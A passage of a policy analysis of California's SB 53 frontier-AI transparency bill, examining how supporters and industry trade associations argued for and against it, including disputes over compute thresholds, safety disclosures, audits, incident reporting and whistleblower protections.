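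Much of the rest of the letter repeats the sponsors' July letter almost word for word, including four arguments the sponsors took from the working group report. The signatories left out CalCompute and the sponsors' claim that companies were already doing most of what the bill required. That claim would have fit poorly with the warning that the same companies could not be trusted.

The copying also left mistakes. The letter correctly states near the start that developers would report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but later it still has them reporting to the Attorney General, as in July, although Wiener had changed this on 5 September. It also uses the old name for the safety frameworks, "safety and security protocols". These errors did not affect the law or the main argument, but they suggest few of the signatories checked the details against the final bill. The new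 opening on social media probably mattered more to most of them.

### How much work the supporters did

Eleven of the 16 supporters added to the Assembly's list by September also signed the letter to Newsom. Those eleven and Anthropic are the only names on the Assembly's September list that are missing from the Senate's list of 9 September. The eleven most likely registered together, through a joint letter that one of the organisers circulated. If so, their support was no less sincere, but it reflects one recruiting effort more than eleven separate campaigns.

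Few supporters spoke at the hearings. In July, seven people declared support after the two main witnesses. Two of them represented sponsors, and the others included representatives of the labour federation, TechEquity Action and the University of California. In September, only the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the Omidyar Network did so. No child-safety or privacy group spoke at either hearing, though the September one was held at short notice in the last days of the session. A few weeks before the September hearing, Encode brought 20 high-school and college students to the Capitol to lobby for AI legislation.

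The list also gives every supporter one line, whether it is a single university laboratory or a federation with 2.3 million members. No July supporter had left the list by September, but staff warned that positions might be out of date, so this is weak evidence that all of them liked the amended text. Some later regretted what the amendments had removed.

Even so, a long list was useful to Wiener and the sponsors. The committee's opening summary described the supporters in July as a coalition of "technology advocacy groups" and in September as "a large coalition of civil society, labor, AI safety groups, and Anthropic". A legislator who read only the first two pages would have learned that unions supported the bill, though the unions did little publicly for it beyond registering and Fernandez's one sentence in July.

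## What did the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA want changed?

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) offered to drop their opposition to SB 53 if Wiener changed it. They explained their terms in a letter on 12 July 2025 and another in September, after he had amended the bill again. They mainly wanted the bill to cover risky models instead of large developers. They also wanted companies to publish less detail and to have 60 days to correct a violation before paying a penalty.

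### The three associations and their offer

CalChamber represents businesses across the state's economy. TechNet and CCIA are national associations of technology companies, and CCIA's members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In the text that committee staff reproduced, the associations did not say which members had shaped their requests. But in CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, a 2024 flyer against SB 1047, a coalition led by CalChamber wrote that many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI. Most of the signatories were leading AI developers, so the associations probably spoke for several of the companies that SB 53 would regulate, as well as for many that only use AI.

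All three registered as "oppose unless amended", as did the Insights Association, which represents market researchers. Unlike outright opposition, this position gives a bill's author a reason to negotiate. The group gives up little by taking it, because it decides for itself whether the changes go far enough. In July the associations wrote that they could not support SB 53 "in its current form" but expected that amendments could fix the problems. They called their comments "only our initial views". Wiener held talks with TechNet.

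The associations' members did not all want the same changes. In July the associations put requests about false statements, incident deadlines, modified models, transparency reports and confidential information under a heading about "competing viewpoints in industry". They said legislators must take these viewpoints seriously to avoid giving some companies an advantage, but did not say who disagreed with whom. Companies that let anyone download and modify their models would probably have been hurt most by remaining responsible for modified copies. Those that already published detailed safety documents would have had less reason to oppose a duty to publish them. Divided members usually find it easier to agree on reducing a bill's demands than on an alternative, which may be why the associations never proposed their own wording for the bill's scope.

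### Why they had refused to negotiate over SB 1047

CalChamber (2024) led the business coalition against SB 1047. In May 2024, a coalition letter published by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) opposed the bill outright and argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other groups asked Newsom to veto it, writing that there was "no fixing this bill" and that amendments had dealt only with issues at its edges.

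The three associations had three main complaints about SB 1047. The bill would have made developers liable for harm from models that other people built on theirs, which the associations compared to making an engine's designer guarantee that nobody would use the engine in a dangerous car. It would also have required data centres to investigate some of their customers, and developers to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 had none of these provisions, and in July 2025 the associations thanked Wiener for concentrating on transparency.

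The difference between the bills explains most of the change in position, but federal policy had changed too. In 2024 the associations had relied on President Biden's executive order on AI and on the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump had since rescinded the order, which made it harder to argue that California should leave the matter to the federal government. The associations did not make that argument in the parts of the 2025 letters that staff reproduced. They had not opposed all state legislation in 2024, since they told Newsom that they would support a state order or bill the following year, perhaps based on federal safety standards.

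The 2024 coalition did not take a common position on SB 53. By mid-July 2025, four of its 14 members had registered as "oppose unless amended", and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The other nine, including the National Venture Capital Association, had not registered a position with the committee.

### Large developers or risky models

The bill text that the associations criticised in July defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The definition did not mention revenue or staff, but the associations treated it as a test of a company's resources because the bill's findings stated that the threshold "captures only highly resourced developers". That reading was fair in practice, since training on that scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

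The three groups argued that the amount of computation is a poor measure of what a model can do, and that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. They wanted the state to use computation as a first filter at most. They cited Newsom's warning about smaller, specialised models in his SB 1047 veto message, and gave DeepSeek as an example.

The associations quoted the working group accurately on the idea of a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for caution about computation, including that training methods are becoming more efficient and that computation does not reveal how widely people use a model. But the associations left out the sentence after the one they quoted, which calls computation perhaps the most attractive of the cost-based measures. The report also lists its advantages earlier, including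 that a developer can estimate it before training begins.

The associations were less careful about DeepSeek. Their sentence on small entities follows the working group's wording almost exactly, without quotation marks, and they then wrote that the group had "validated" their concerns. They had objected to equating size with risk in 2024, before the group existed, but the DeepSeek example and much of the phrasing came from the report they cited as confirmation.

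Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the same passage about an initial filter but drew a different conclusion. Wiener agreed to add the revenue test to avoid burdening startups. With that change, the bill did depend on the developer's size, so the associations' main objection fitted it better in September than in July.

In September the three groups quoted a passage in which the working group cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. They cut a sentence noting that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by measures such as head count, but the cut does not distort the passage. They also left out advice from elsewhere in the report that weakens their case. The working group recommended matching a threshold to the law's purpose, and wrote that an exemption based on head count or revenue may be appropriate if the aim is to encourage startups,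 which was the committee's stated aim.

Only half of the quoted warning applies to SB 53. A revenue test can miss small developers with powerful models, but SB 53 mostly spares large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A bank or retailer with high revenue has no duties under the bill unless it has also trained a model above the compute threshold.

The sponsors never answered the associations by name. In their July letter, they relied on the Attorney General's duty to alert the Legislature to address the issue of small developers. On 24 September, Encode and its allies told Newsom that the bill covered "the largest, highest-impact developers". In effect, the sponsors proposed to start with the companies most likely to build dangerous models and extend the law later if needed. This is a reasonable start, but the state could be slow to respond to a dangerous model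 from a small company.

### The Attorney General's power to redraw the scope

The associations thought the Attorney General's power to redefine "large developer" was too narrow, because the Attorney General could not use it to respond to evidence that a smaller company's model was dangerous. They also thought it was too broad, because it let an official without technical expertise decide whom the law covered, a choice they believed belonged to the Legislature. They acknowledged the conflict between these objections, calling it "a tension at the heart of the bill".

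The three associations exaggerated when they warned of "unfettered or unchecked" authority. The bill told the Attorney General which companies to include and which factors to weigh, and required input from academics, industry and the open-source community. But the associations read one provision more accurately than the committee's staff, who wrote that the Attorney General would be required to update the definition. The text said only that the Attorney General "may" do so each year, so, as the associations pointed out, the Attorney General could have waited five years.

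The three groups did not commit to an alternative. They suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might work better, and they raised the idea of tying the bill to future national or international tests of what AI models can do.

The associations accurately quoted the working group's call for thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated". But the group's main example was the European Union's AI Act, which lets a regulator consider other measures of a model's importance and lets a scientific panel alert it to risky models that the thresholds miss. The example supports giving an agency some power over scope, though it also supports the associations' point about expertise, since SB 53 gave the Attorney General no such panel. The associations did not raise the issue again in September, because Wiener had by then replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly recommendations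 to the Legislature from the Department of Technology.

### Three overlapping definitions

The July bill defined "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability". Every catastrophic risk had to involve a dangerous capability, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The associations found the three terms confusing and wanted Wiener to unify them as far as possible. They also objected that the harm in a catastrophic risk could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", because many small harms over time could then be counted together.

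The groups' more important request was to limit the definitions to dangers that advanced AI adds. They cited the working group's advice to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. They argued that the bill's definition was too broad because existing software can already help someone carry out a cyberattack. Committee staff quoted the same advice but thought the bill followed it because, in their view, each capability it listed had required expert knowledge before frontier models existed.

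The associations wanted to exclude publicly available information, blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, among other things. The marginal-risk test supports the first exclusion, because a model that repeats what anyone can find online adds little danger. It does not support excluding cyber threats altogether, because Bommasani and colleagues listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks with growing evidence. They also quoted Google's statement that versions of its Gemini model due within months might be able to give significant help with major cyberattacks.

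### What companies would have to publish

The July bill required developers to describe their safety protocols "in specific detail". The associations wanted it to require less detail. One of their two reasons was that testing methods change, and a company should not have to keep using an inferior safeguard just because it had published it. The bill already let a company change its protocol if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

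The other reason was security. The associations objected particularly to requiring companies to publish how they protect their model weights, which they compared to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. But the bill let companies make any redactions necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they described what kind of information they had removed and why.

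The associations also cited the working group, which had advised caution in disclosing "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities". That advice is about known weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. But the group called transparency about the practices companies use to protect model weights "a clear priority". Directly after its advice about vulnerabilities, it also rejected "security through obscurity", the idea that a system is safer if nobody knows how it works.

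The associations also wanted to replace the new transparency reports with model cards, the documents many developers already publish with their models. Companies would add only a high-level summary of their tests and of any outside involvement. This would have avoided duplicate paperwork, which the working group also wanted to minimise. But model cards vary so much in detail that accepting them without minimum contents would have left much of the problem the bill was meant to solve.

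The associations also wanted companies to be able to redact "other confidential or proprietary information". This was a very broad exemption, because a company can treat almost any internal document as confidential.

### Contractors and whistleblowers

The bill's whistleblower protections defined "employee" to include contractors. The associations objected that this could confuse the legal distinction between the two and lead to later disputes over workers' status. They suggested a new term, "covered person", for both employees and contractors, which would have kept contractors protected. Wiener went further in September and removed contractors from the protections.

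The associations also worried that employees could misuse the protections and expose trade secrets or damage a company's reputation. They thought too many people would qualify, including anyone who worked on testing a model. This part of the letter used "critical risk", a term Wiener had replaced on 8 July, so they may have drafted it in response to the spring version of the bill.

### Mistakes, deadlines and penalties

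The July bill banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including honest mistakes. The associations wanted the ban to cover only intentional violations or, failing that, only intentional and reckless ones. Some protection for honest mistakes makes sense when the science is uncertain. But the Attorney General would have needed evidence mostly held by the company to prove intent, so covering recklessness as well would have been the better compromise.

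They also wanted more flexibility in the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, because a company might not know all the facts by then. The bill, however, required a report to include only the date, the reason the event qualified and "a short and plain statement" of what had happened. New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision, allowed only 72 hours.

The associations had a stronger case on modified models. When a developer releases a model's weights, other people can retrain the model without the developer's knowledge. The associations wanted Wiener to clarify that the original developer would not be responsible for those changes or have to report incidents involving systems it did not control. Bommasani and colleagues partly supported this in a footnote, writing that lawmakers may want different duties for the original developer and for a company that modifies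 its model. A complete exemption, however, could leave no one required to report a disaster. If someone cheaply removed a model's safeguards and caused one, the original developer would have no duty to report it, and the person who modified the model might be too small for the law to cover.

The associations asked for a right to cure of at least 60 days, so that a company could correct a violation without paying a penalty. They also wanted the state to penalise only material failures, not paperwork errors. The committee's July amendments gave companies 30 days, and only for a first violation of the least serious kind. This was a sensible limit, because a company can fix a late document by publishing it but cannot undo the effects of hiding a dangerous incident. If the 60 days had applied to every violation, a company that missed the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident could have avoided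 a penalty by reporting it two months after the state caught the violation.

### What changed in the September letter

By September the associations welcomed "meaningful improvements", but their position was still "oppose unless amended". The table compares their July letter with their September letter, which staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced without its beginning and end. Some demands that seem to have been dropped may therefore appear in the missing parts.

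| Subject | Request in July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Focus on model risk, not developer size | Kept, now against the $500 million revenue test |
| Computation | Use it only as a first filter | Dropped |
| Attorney General | No unchecked power to change the scope | Dropped |
| Risk definitions | Unify them and focus on added risk | Dropped |
| Published information | Less detail and broader redactions | Redactions kept, with a new objection to confidential reports |
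| Transparency reports | Accept existing model cards | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers | Do not define contractors as employees | Replaced by a case against any separate rules |
| False statements | Require intent | Dropped |
| Incident reports | More flexibility in the 15-day deadline | Kept |
| Modified models | Separate original and downstream developers | Kept |
| Enforcement | 60-day right to cure, material failures only | Kept, with a new objection to the $1 million penalty |

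Most of the demands that the associations dropped concerned provisions that Wiener had since changed. One new objection was to a requirement that companies send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The associations called quarterly reporting unnecessary, without mentioning that a company could propose another reasonable schedule, and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries. They also claimed that the working group "warns against this level of disclosure", citing the same passage on vulnerabilities as in July.

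This is the least accurate use of the report in either letter. The passage is about making information public, but these summaries would be confidential. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that companies could confidentially give the government sensitive commercial information "at little risk", assuming that it kept the information secure. The associations could reasonably ask whether the Office of Emergency Services could keep it secure, but the working group had not warned against asking companies for the information.

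The associations also overstated the penalties when they wrote that the bill "imposes a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". $1 million was the maximum fine, and the amount depended on how serious the violation was.

Their largest addition was an argument against any special whistleblower rules for AI. In July they had proposed changes to those rules, but now they argued that existing law was enough and that different rules for one industry would cause confusion. They preferred to protect only people who report illegal conduct, because it is then clear which reports the law covers, whereas they thought researchers could reasonably disagree about whether an experiment was dangerous.

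Part of this argument is sound. California already protects employees who report a violation of state law. Once SB 53 required companies to follow their own safety frameworks, that protection would also cover employees who reported a breach of one. The special rules therefore matter most when a company's conduct is dangerous but legal. The working group had identified this gap, and the associations cited no existing law that would fill it. They pointed to section 6310 of the state's Labor Code, but it protects people who report unsafe working conditions, not dangers to the public.

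The associations cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a federal example, wrongly saying that it protects employees who report "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". That act is about corporate fraud, and the phrase comes from the law that protects whistleblowers in the federal government. The associations then criticised SB 53 for using almost the same words, a "specific and substantial danger", which they called inherently subjective. They could not reasonably present the standard as adequate in federal law but unworkable in SB 53.

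### Can the bill be too narrow and too burdensome at once?

In both letters, the associations complained that SB 53 missed dangerous small models while imposing heavy costs on responsible developers. Both complaints can be true, because any simple threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls compute thresholds a simple but imprecise way to categorise models.

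Designing a scope that would satisfy both complaints is much harder. For the law to cover dangerous models of any size, someone has to test models to find out which are dangerous. A developer can estimate computation before training, but it can only measure a model's capabilities afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues considered thresholds based on risk tests promising, but asked which tests were trustworthy enough to use. Small companies would have to pay for testing even if their models turned out to be harmless, so the associations' members would probably have liked such a law even less.

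Filtering models by training computation, then testing the capabilities of those above the threshold, would reduce these costs. Experts recommend using computation in roughly this way. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes it as a way for regulators to identify models of potential concern, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds serve different purposes and cannot replace one another. But a filter set at 10^26 operations would still miss the small, specialised models that the associations warned about. DeepSeek was known for building strong models with relatively little computation, so it might have escaped such a filter whatever its revenue. To include similar companies, the state would have to set the filter much lower and test many more models.

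The associations came closest to a proposal in September, when they asked for "a risk-based framework for all frontier models". Taken literally, this would keep the compute threshold but remove the revenue test, giving smaller frontier developers the same duties as large ones. The associations also wrote as if the bill exempted the smaller developers entirely, although by then it gave them lighter duties.

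The associations offered little evidence that the costs were high. Neither letter included an estimate, and their request to rely on existing model cards implies that companies were already doing some of the work. They pointed out a weakness in the bill with their argument about small models, but did little to fix it. Apart from the general appeal for a risk-based scope, none of their requested changes would have given small developers any new duties, and most would have reduced the duties of large ones.

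## Why did other trade associations oppose the bill outright?

Four trade associations asked the Legislature or Governor Newsom to stop SB 53, without offering to drop their opposition in exchange for specific amendments. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG) had registered as opponents by mid-July 2025. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) and the Business Software Alliance (BSA) wrote in August. Some wanted California to regulate uses of AI instead of models, and some wanted Congress to act instead of California. Meeting either demand would have required Wiener to write a different bill. CTA and BSA also objected to the yearly third-party audits that the Assembly privacy committee had added in July.

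### Who the opponents were

*Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), a Chamber of Progress press release against SB 1047, describes the group as a "center-left tech industry policy coalition" and mentions its "corporate partners". The release announced a letter in which Chamber of Progress, SVLG, NetChoice, TechFreedom, the Bay Area Council and others asked Newsom to veto the bill. The signatories called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "theoretical" and the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real". Of the eight groups named in the release, only Chamber of Progress and SVLG were on the committee's July list of opponents of SB 53.

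The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which organises the CES technology fair, told Newsom that it represents more than 1,200 American companies, from startups to global businesses. The Business Software Alliance (2025) mainly represents companies that sell software to other businesses. It named 40 members in its letter, including Adobe, Salesforce, Microsoft and OpenAI.

SVLG, a regional business association, made much less of a public case against the bill. Committee staff quoted Chamber of Progress at length in July, but not SVLG. *Statement from SVLG CEO Ahmad Thomas on Veto of California AI Bill* (2024) had applauded the veto of SB 1047 and warned that the bill's approach would have a "chilling effect" on responsible AI development. When Newsom signed SB 53, KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* named SVLG among the opponents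 and quoted Thomas on the need to strengthen California's lead in AI. These positions are general, and it remains unclear which provisions of SB 53 SVLG objected to.

In the summary of its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named only SVLG and Chamber of Progress as outright opponents. A legislator who relied on that summary would have underestimated the opposition, because CTA had written to the governor and BSA to a different committee. Neither the summary nor the July list includes the Los Angeles County Business Federation, a coalition of local business groups.

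### Chamber of Progress on vague risks and forced disclosure

Chamber of Progress responded to the expanded bill of 8 July in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced for its 16 July hearing. The group argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and covered hypothetical scenarios that might not reflect what AI can do. It objected in particular to the inclusion of the risk that a model might evade human control. Without clear technical criteria, it wrote, companies could face investigation or liability for what a model might enable rather than what it had done.

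Experts disagreed about loss of control, as the committee's staff acknowledged. The July bill required a company to describe how it tested for this risk but let it choose the tests. The company risked a penalty if it failed to publish or follow its safety protocol, or misled the public about the risk, but it was not liable just because its model posed the risk.

The vagueness mattered more for the whistleblower provisions, which protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree about that, but the company would break the law only if it punished or silenced the employee.

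Chamber of Progress also misquoted the definition, writing that the bill covered scenarios in which a model was "materially likely" to cause harm. Those words are not in the definition of 8 July, which referred to a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities would "materially contribute" to mass casualties or enormous damage. The real wording was, if anything, broader, because a risk can be foreseeable without being likely, so the group could have made a stronger case by quoting it accurately.

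Its other main complaint was about disclosure. It argued that the safety protocols required detailed planning for "every conceivable misuse scenario", and that publishing a transparency report with each new model would help competitors and attackers. The first claim was exaggerated, because the protocols covered only catastrophic risk, and a company could exclude models that posed no material risk of that kind.

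The second claim was more plausible, because a report on how a company tests a model and limits its dangers could help someone get around those limits. The bill allowed redactions for this reason, but Chamber of Progress argued that even explaining a redaction could reveal a weakness. The group did not mention that a company had to explain a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A company could therefore have left out any part of the explanation that would have exposed a vulnerability.

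### CTA's request for five vetoes

CTA wrote to Newsom on 12 August, while SB 53 was still in the Assembly. Its chief executive, Gary Shapiro, and its president, Kinsey Fabrizio, asked him to veto SB 53 and four other AI bills if they reached him in their current form. The other four dealt with automated decisions about people (AB 1018), labelling AI-generated content (AB 853), automated decisions at work (SB 7) and AI in healthcare (SB 503). The condition left some room for amendments, although CTA did not list any that would satisfy it on SB 53.

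CTA acknowledged "meaningful engagement with industry" on SB 53 but argued that the bill "still does not get it right". It thought only the federal government should regulate a technology of such strategic importance, because different rules in each state would slow the development of models and make them less available. It gave New York's RAISE Act as an example of such rules.

A company that sells the same model everywhere has reason to prefer one set of rules. But CTA made this argument to Governor Newsom, who had already rejected a version of it in the SB 1047 veto message that CTA praised and quoted. In that message, he explicitly disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's potential effects on national security. CTA did not explain why he should change his mind.

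CTA also reminded Newsom that it ranks states on how well their policies suit technology startups. It warned that any one of the five bills would probably lower California's position, because future rankings would take AI into account. CTA chooses what the ranking measures, so a lower position would mostly show that CTA disliked the laws and would not be independent evidence that they had harmed startups.

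Citing a CalChamber analysis, CTA estimated that SB 7 would cost up to $1 billion, but it gave no estimate for SB 53. Besides the audits, it objected to the definition of catastrophic risk and to the timing and scope of transparency reports. It also objected to measuring computation by cost, although the bill no longer did so.

### Should the rules follow uses instead of models?

BSA wrote to the Appropriations Committee on 21 August, the day after the bill went onto the suspense file. Like CTA, BSA preferred a single national law, though it accepted that states were taking the lead on AI, as they had on privacy. It objected mainly that SB 53 regulated a technology instead of its high-risk uses. BSA argued that a foundation model supporting a hospital or a power grid needs different safeguards from the same model helping someone write an email or invent a recipe. It added that large businesses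 using a model usually have experts and internal policies to manage the risks, unlike individuals.

Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, saying it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The argument works well for many harms, such as hiring discrimination and dangerous medical advice, that depend heavily on who uses an AI system and for what. A law can place duties on the employer or the hospital.

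Rules for responsible use work much less well for the harms in SB 53. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon will not follow them, so the developer is in a better position to reduce the danger. If someone steals a model's weights, or the model escapes its developer's control during internal work, the harm may begin before the model has any customers. The same model may also suggest recipes and be one that could help with a weapon, so the developer cannot set rules for itself as if these uses belonged to separate products.

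BSA also called the bill "extremely prescriptive". It counted ten kinds of information that a company had to include in its safety protocol, which matches the text after the July amendments. But all ten were disclosure requirements. Bauer-Kahan said, in a remark quoted by Bloomberg Law, that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols".

BSA's objection to the definitions partly conflicted with its desire for flexibility. It wrote that "assist in" a cyberattack, "evade" control and "materially contribute" were too vague to give companies a measurable threshold for testing their models. The July amendments left companies to set their own thresholds and explain how they would tell when a model had reached one. That gave companies the flexibility BSA wanted, but not the certainty it also wanted. The state could have provided more certainty by defining the thresholds itself, but that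 would have made the bill more prescriptive.

### The case against audits

CTA said its major concern was the audits, which would have begun in 2030. It said that the feasibility, scope and privacy risks of audits had been among the problems with SB 1047, and that the Legislature had "moved in the wrong direction" by adding audits to SB 53. It made a similar complaint about SB 503, the healthcare bill, which the same committee had also amended on 16 July to add audits.

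BSA objected that businesses had few established ways to identify a competent AI auditor, and that auditors had no comprehensive, uniform standards to apply. Auditors in accounting and financial services, by contrast, work to professional standards. BSA doubted that AI auditing would be mature enough even by 2030.

Supporters of the audits largely accepted this description of the market. The committee's staff noted that people commenting on the working group's draft report had raised the same problems, including the difficulty outside evaluators have in getting access to models. But BSA wanted the standards to come first, while staff argued that a future legal requirement would encourage auditors to develop them. With the requirement, companies might have had to pay for poor audits in 2030, but if the state waited for a mature profession, there might be too little paid work for one to develop.

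Lawmakers were also considering Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which would have partly addressed BSA's concern about choosing an auditor. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the bill would have let AI auditors enrol with the state and held them to minimum standards of transparency, confidentiality and ethical conduct. It would not have supplied the missing technical standards, and critics objected to that bill too on the grounds that AI auditing was immature.

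The limited scope of the audits weakens BSA's argument about standards. The auditor only had to check whether the company complied with its own protocol and point out where the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without determining how dangerous the model is. Auditors had to employ or contract at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of AI models.

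BSA's other objection was that auditors might see trade secrets or customers' personal information, and that access to the AI system itself could create a security risk. The concern was reasonable, because the bill gave auditors access to the company's compliance documents and any other material "reasonably necessary" for the assessment, without detailed rules for protecting what they saw. Contracts could have dealt with much of this, as they do when companies hire other outside auditors.

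BSA was wrong to write that the bill "offers no protection" for confidential information in the summary the auditor had to send to the attorney general. The July amendments exempted those summaries from public-records requests. They also barred the attorney general from revealing trade secrets in the yearly public report, though the attorney general could share the summaries with other parts of government.

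Instead of audits, BSA recommended internal impact assessments and the measures in a voluntary risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These could help a careful company find problems, but outsiders could not use them to verify that the company had kept its promises, which was the main purpose of an audit. Committee staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. The Appropriations Committee removed the audits from the bill eight days after BSA wrote.

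### A clerical error as a safety incident

BSA had a stronger argument about incident reports. The August text counted any "unauthorized access" to a model's weights as a critical safety incident. BSA gave the example of an employee who briefly gains access because of a clerical error and changes nothing. The company would still have had to report it.

BSA had read the text correctly. Even a harmless lapse may show that a company protects its weights badly, and the working group had noted that reporting systems in other fields collect near misses. But if companies had to report every mistaken permission, the attorney general might have struggled to pick out the serious cases. Wiener could have fixed this by limiting the category to deliberate access, or to lapses that put the weights at real risk of theft.

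BSA also asked when the 15 days began. A company might first suspect an incident, later have good reason to believe it happened, and then confirm it. The bill said "discovering", which could refer to any of these stages. This was a useful point about drafting, because companies could have been penalised for choosing the wrong stage. BSA's claim that reporting would divert staff from dealing with the incident was weaker, because the required report was short.

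### An outdated threshold and the burden on startups

Chamber of Progress criticised the bill's "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold", and CTA criticised the "arbitrary nature of measuring compute capability by cost". Neither description matches the bill as it stood when the two groups wrote. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that the expanded July bill had no dollar threshold, unlike New York's RAISE Act.

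An earlier version of SB 53 defined a developer as someone who had trained a model with at least $100 million of computing power at market prices, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), a database copy of the bill collected on 5 March. The bill still had this threshold when the Senate Judiciary Committee considered it in April.

| Version | Who had duties under the bill |
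|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anyone who had trained a model with computing power worth at least $100 million |
| 8 July | Anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| After the 16 July amendments | The same, but only with yearly revenue above $100 million |
| Final law | Anyone above 10^26 operations for some duties, and only those with revenue above $500 million for most |

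Chamber of Progress described the threshold as deciding "eligibility for protections". That fits the March version of the bill, which was mainly about whistleblower protection. The letter also cited sections that Wiener had only just added, so the group had probably updated an older draft and missed this paragraph. CTA wrote five weeks after the change, and may also have relied on an old draft or confused SB 53 with the RAISE Act.

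The error affects only part of Chamber of Progress's criticism. Its complaint that the cost of computing keeps changing was a fair objection to the March test but not to a count of operations. Its argument that the threshold would cover harmless models and miss dangerous small ones applies to either measure. BSA, by contrast, described the threshold accurately, including the new revenue test.

Chamber of Progress also claimed that the safety protocols would create "a heavy administrative burden" for startups and smaller companies. Very few startups could have afforded to train a model above the threshold, even under the 8 July text. The most likely exception was a company that had raised a lot of money but had few staff and little revenue. The 16 July amendments exempted such a company until its revenue passed $100 million.

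The bill counted the computing used for a model's original training run together with any later fine-tuning, meaning further training that adapts the model. A startup that fine-tuned someone else's very large model might therefore have wondered whether it had become the developer of a model above the threshold, and so was covered by the bill. This problem would have supported Chamber of Progress's claim better than the general complaint about paperwork, but the group did not raise it. The revenue test later removed most of the risk for small companies.

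The version of SB 53 that CTA and BSA opposed would have imposed no duties on a startup that trained a frontier model, whereas the final law imposes a few. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* summarises the final law's scope.

The bill could also have affected startups indirectly if large developers had raised prices or delayed models that startups build on. CTA hinted at this when it warned about the availability of models, but none of the groups estimated the effect. They also did not discuss CalCompute, which the bill's supporters presented as a benefit to startups.

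### Whom did the associations speak for?

Few of BSA's members were likely to have trained a model above the threshold. Most of the 40 companies on its list mainly sell business software, and many build on other companies' models. These companies would have had no duties under SB 53. The requirements BSA criticised, for protocols, audits and incident reports, would have applied to only a few members, most clearly OpenAI.

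Some of BSA's other members might even have benefited from the bill. The working group had argued that information about a developer's safety practices helps other companies in the supply chain make their own decisions. A software company choosing a model for its product could have used the published protocols to compare developers. BSA did not discuss this benefit, although it said it was presenting the view of "the enterprise software sector". Its members may have worried more about losing access to new models or paying more for them.

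OpenAI belonged to an association that had told lawmakers it opposed SB 53, so Jason Kwon's later statement that the company had not opposed the bill looks incomplete. The statement may have been true of anything OpenAI sent under its own name. Companies can benefit from this arrangement because an association can take an unpopular position without any one member having to defend it.

OpenAI's and Microsoft's membership in BSA does not show that either company asked for the letter, helped write it or agreed with it. BSA did not say how it had decided its position, and companies join associations for many reasons unrelated to any one state bill. BSA's argument about uses instead of models also suits companies that buy AI, so it need not have come from a developer. Stronger evidence would be a record of a vote, a draft with a company's comments, or a member's public statement for or against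 the letter.

Chamber of Progress says that its corporate partners have no vote on or veto over its positions, and that it does not speak for individual companies. This is a good reason not to attribute its letter to any particular partner. Partners could still have influence, however, because a group that depends on companies for support has reason to avoid positions that would drive many of them away.

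SVLG's later lobbying gives some idea of its priorities. In March 2026, Thomas (2026), in *Statement from SVLG CEO Ahmad Thomas on SB 1074*, opposed a different bill because it would place "sweeping restrictions on the largest technology companies" that could affect the wider industry. Chamber of Progress had made a similar argument about SB 53, that rules for a few very large developers would burden startups. Rules for large companies can affect small ones, but Chamber of Progress did not explain how.

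## What did venture-capital investors do against it?

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup incubator Y Combinator publicly fought SB 1047 in 2024. Neither registered opposition to SB 53 with the Assembly privacy committee in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz instead published a constitutional argument against state AI laws, backed a new super PAC, and criticised SB 53 after Newsom signed it. The two firms also led a lobbying group, the American Innovators Network, which focused most of its visible effort in California on other bills.

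### The campaign against SB 1047

In June 2024 Andreessen Horowitz warned in an open letter that SB 1047 would stifle open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener responded a week later with a public letter accusing the firm and Y Combinator of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders signed another letter claiming that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

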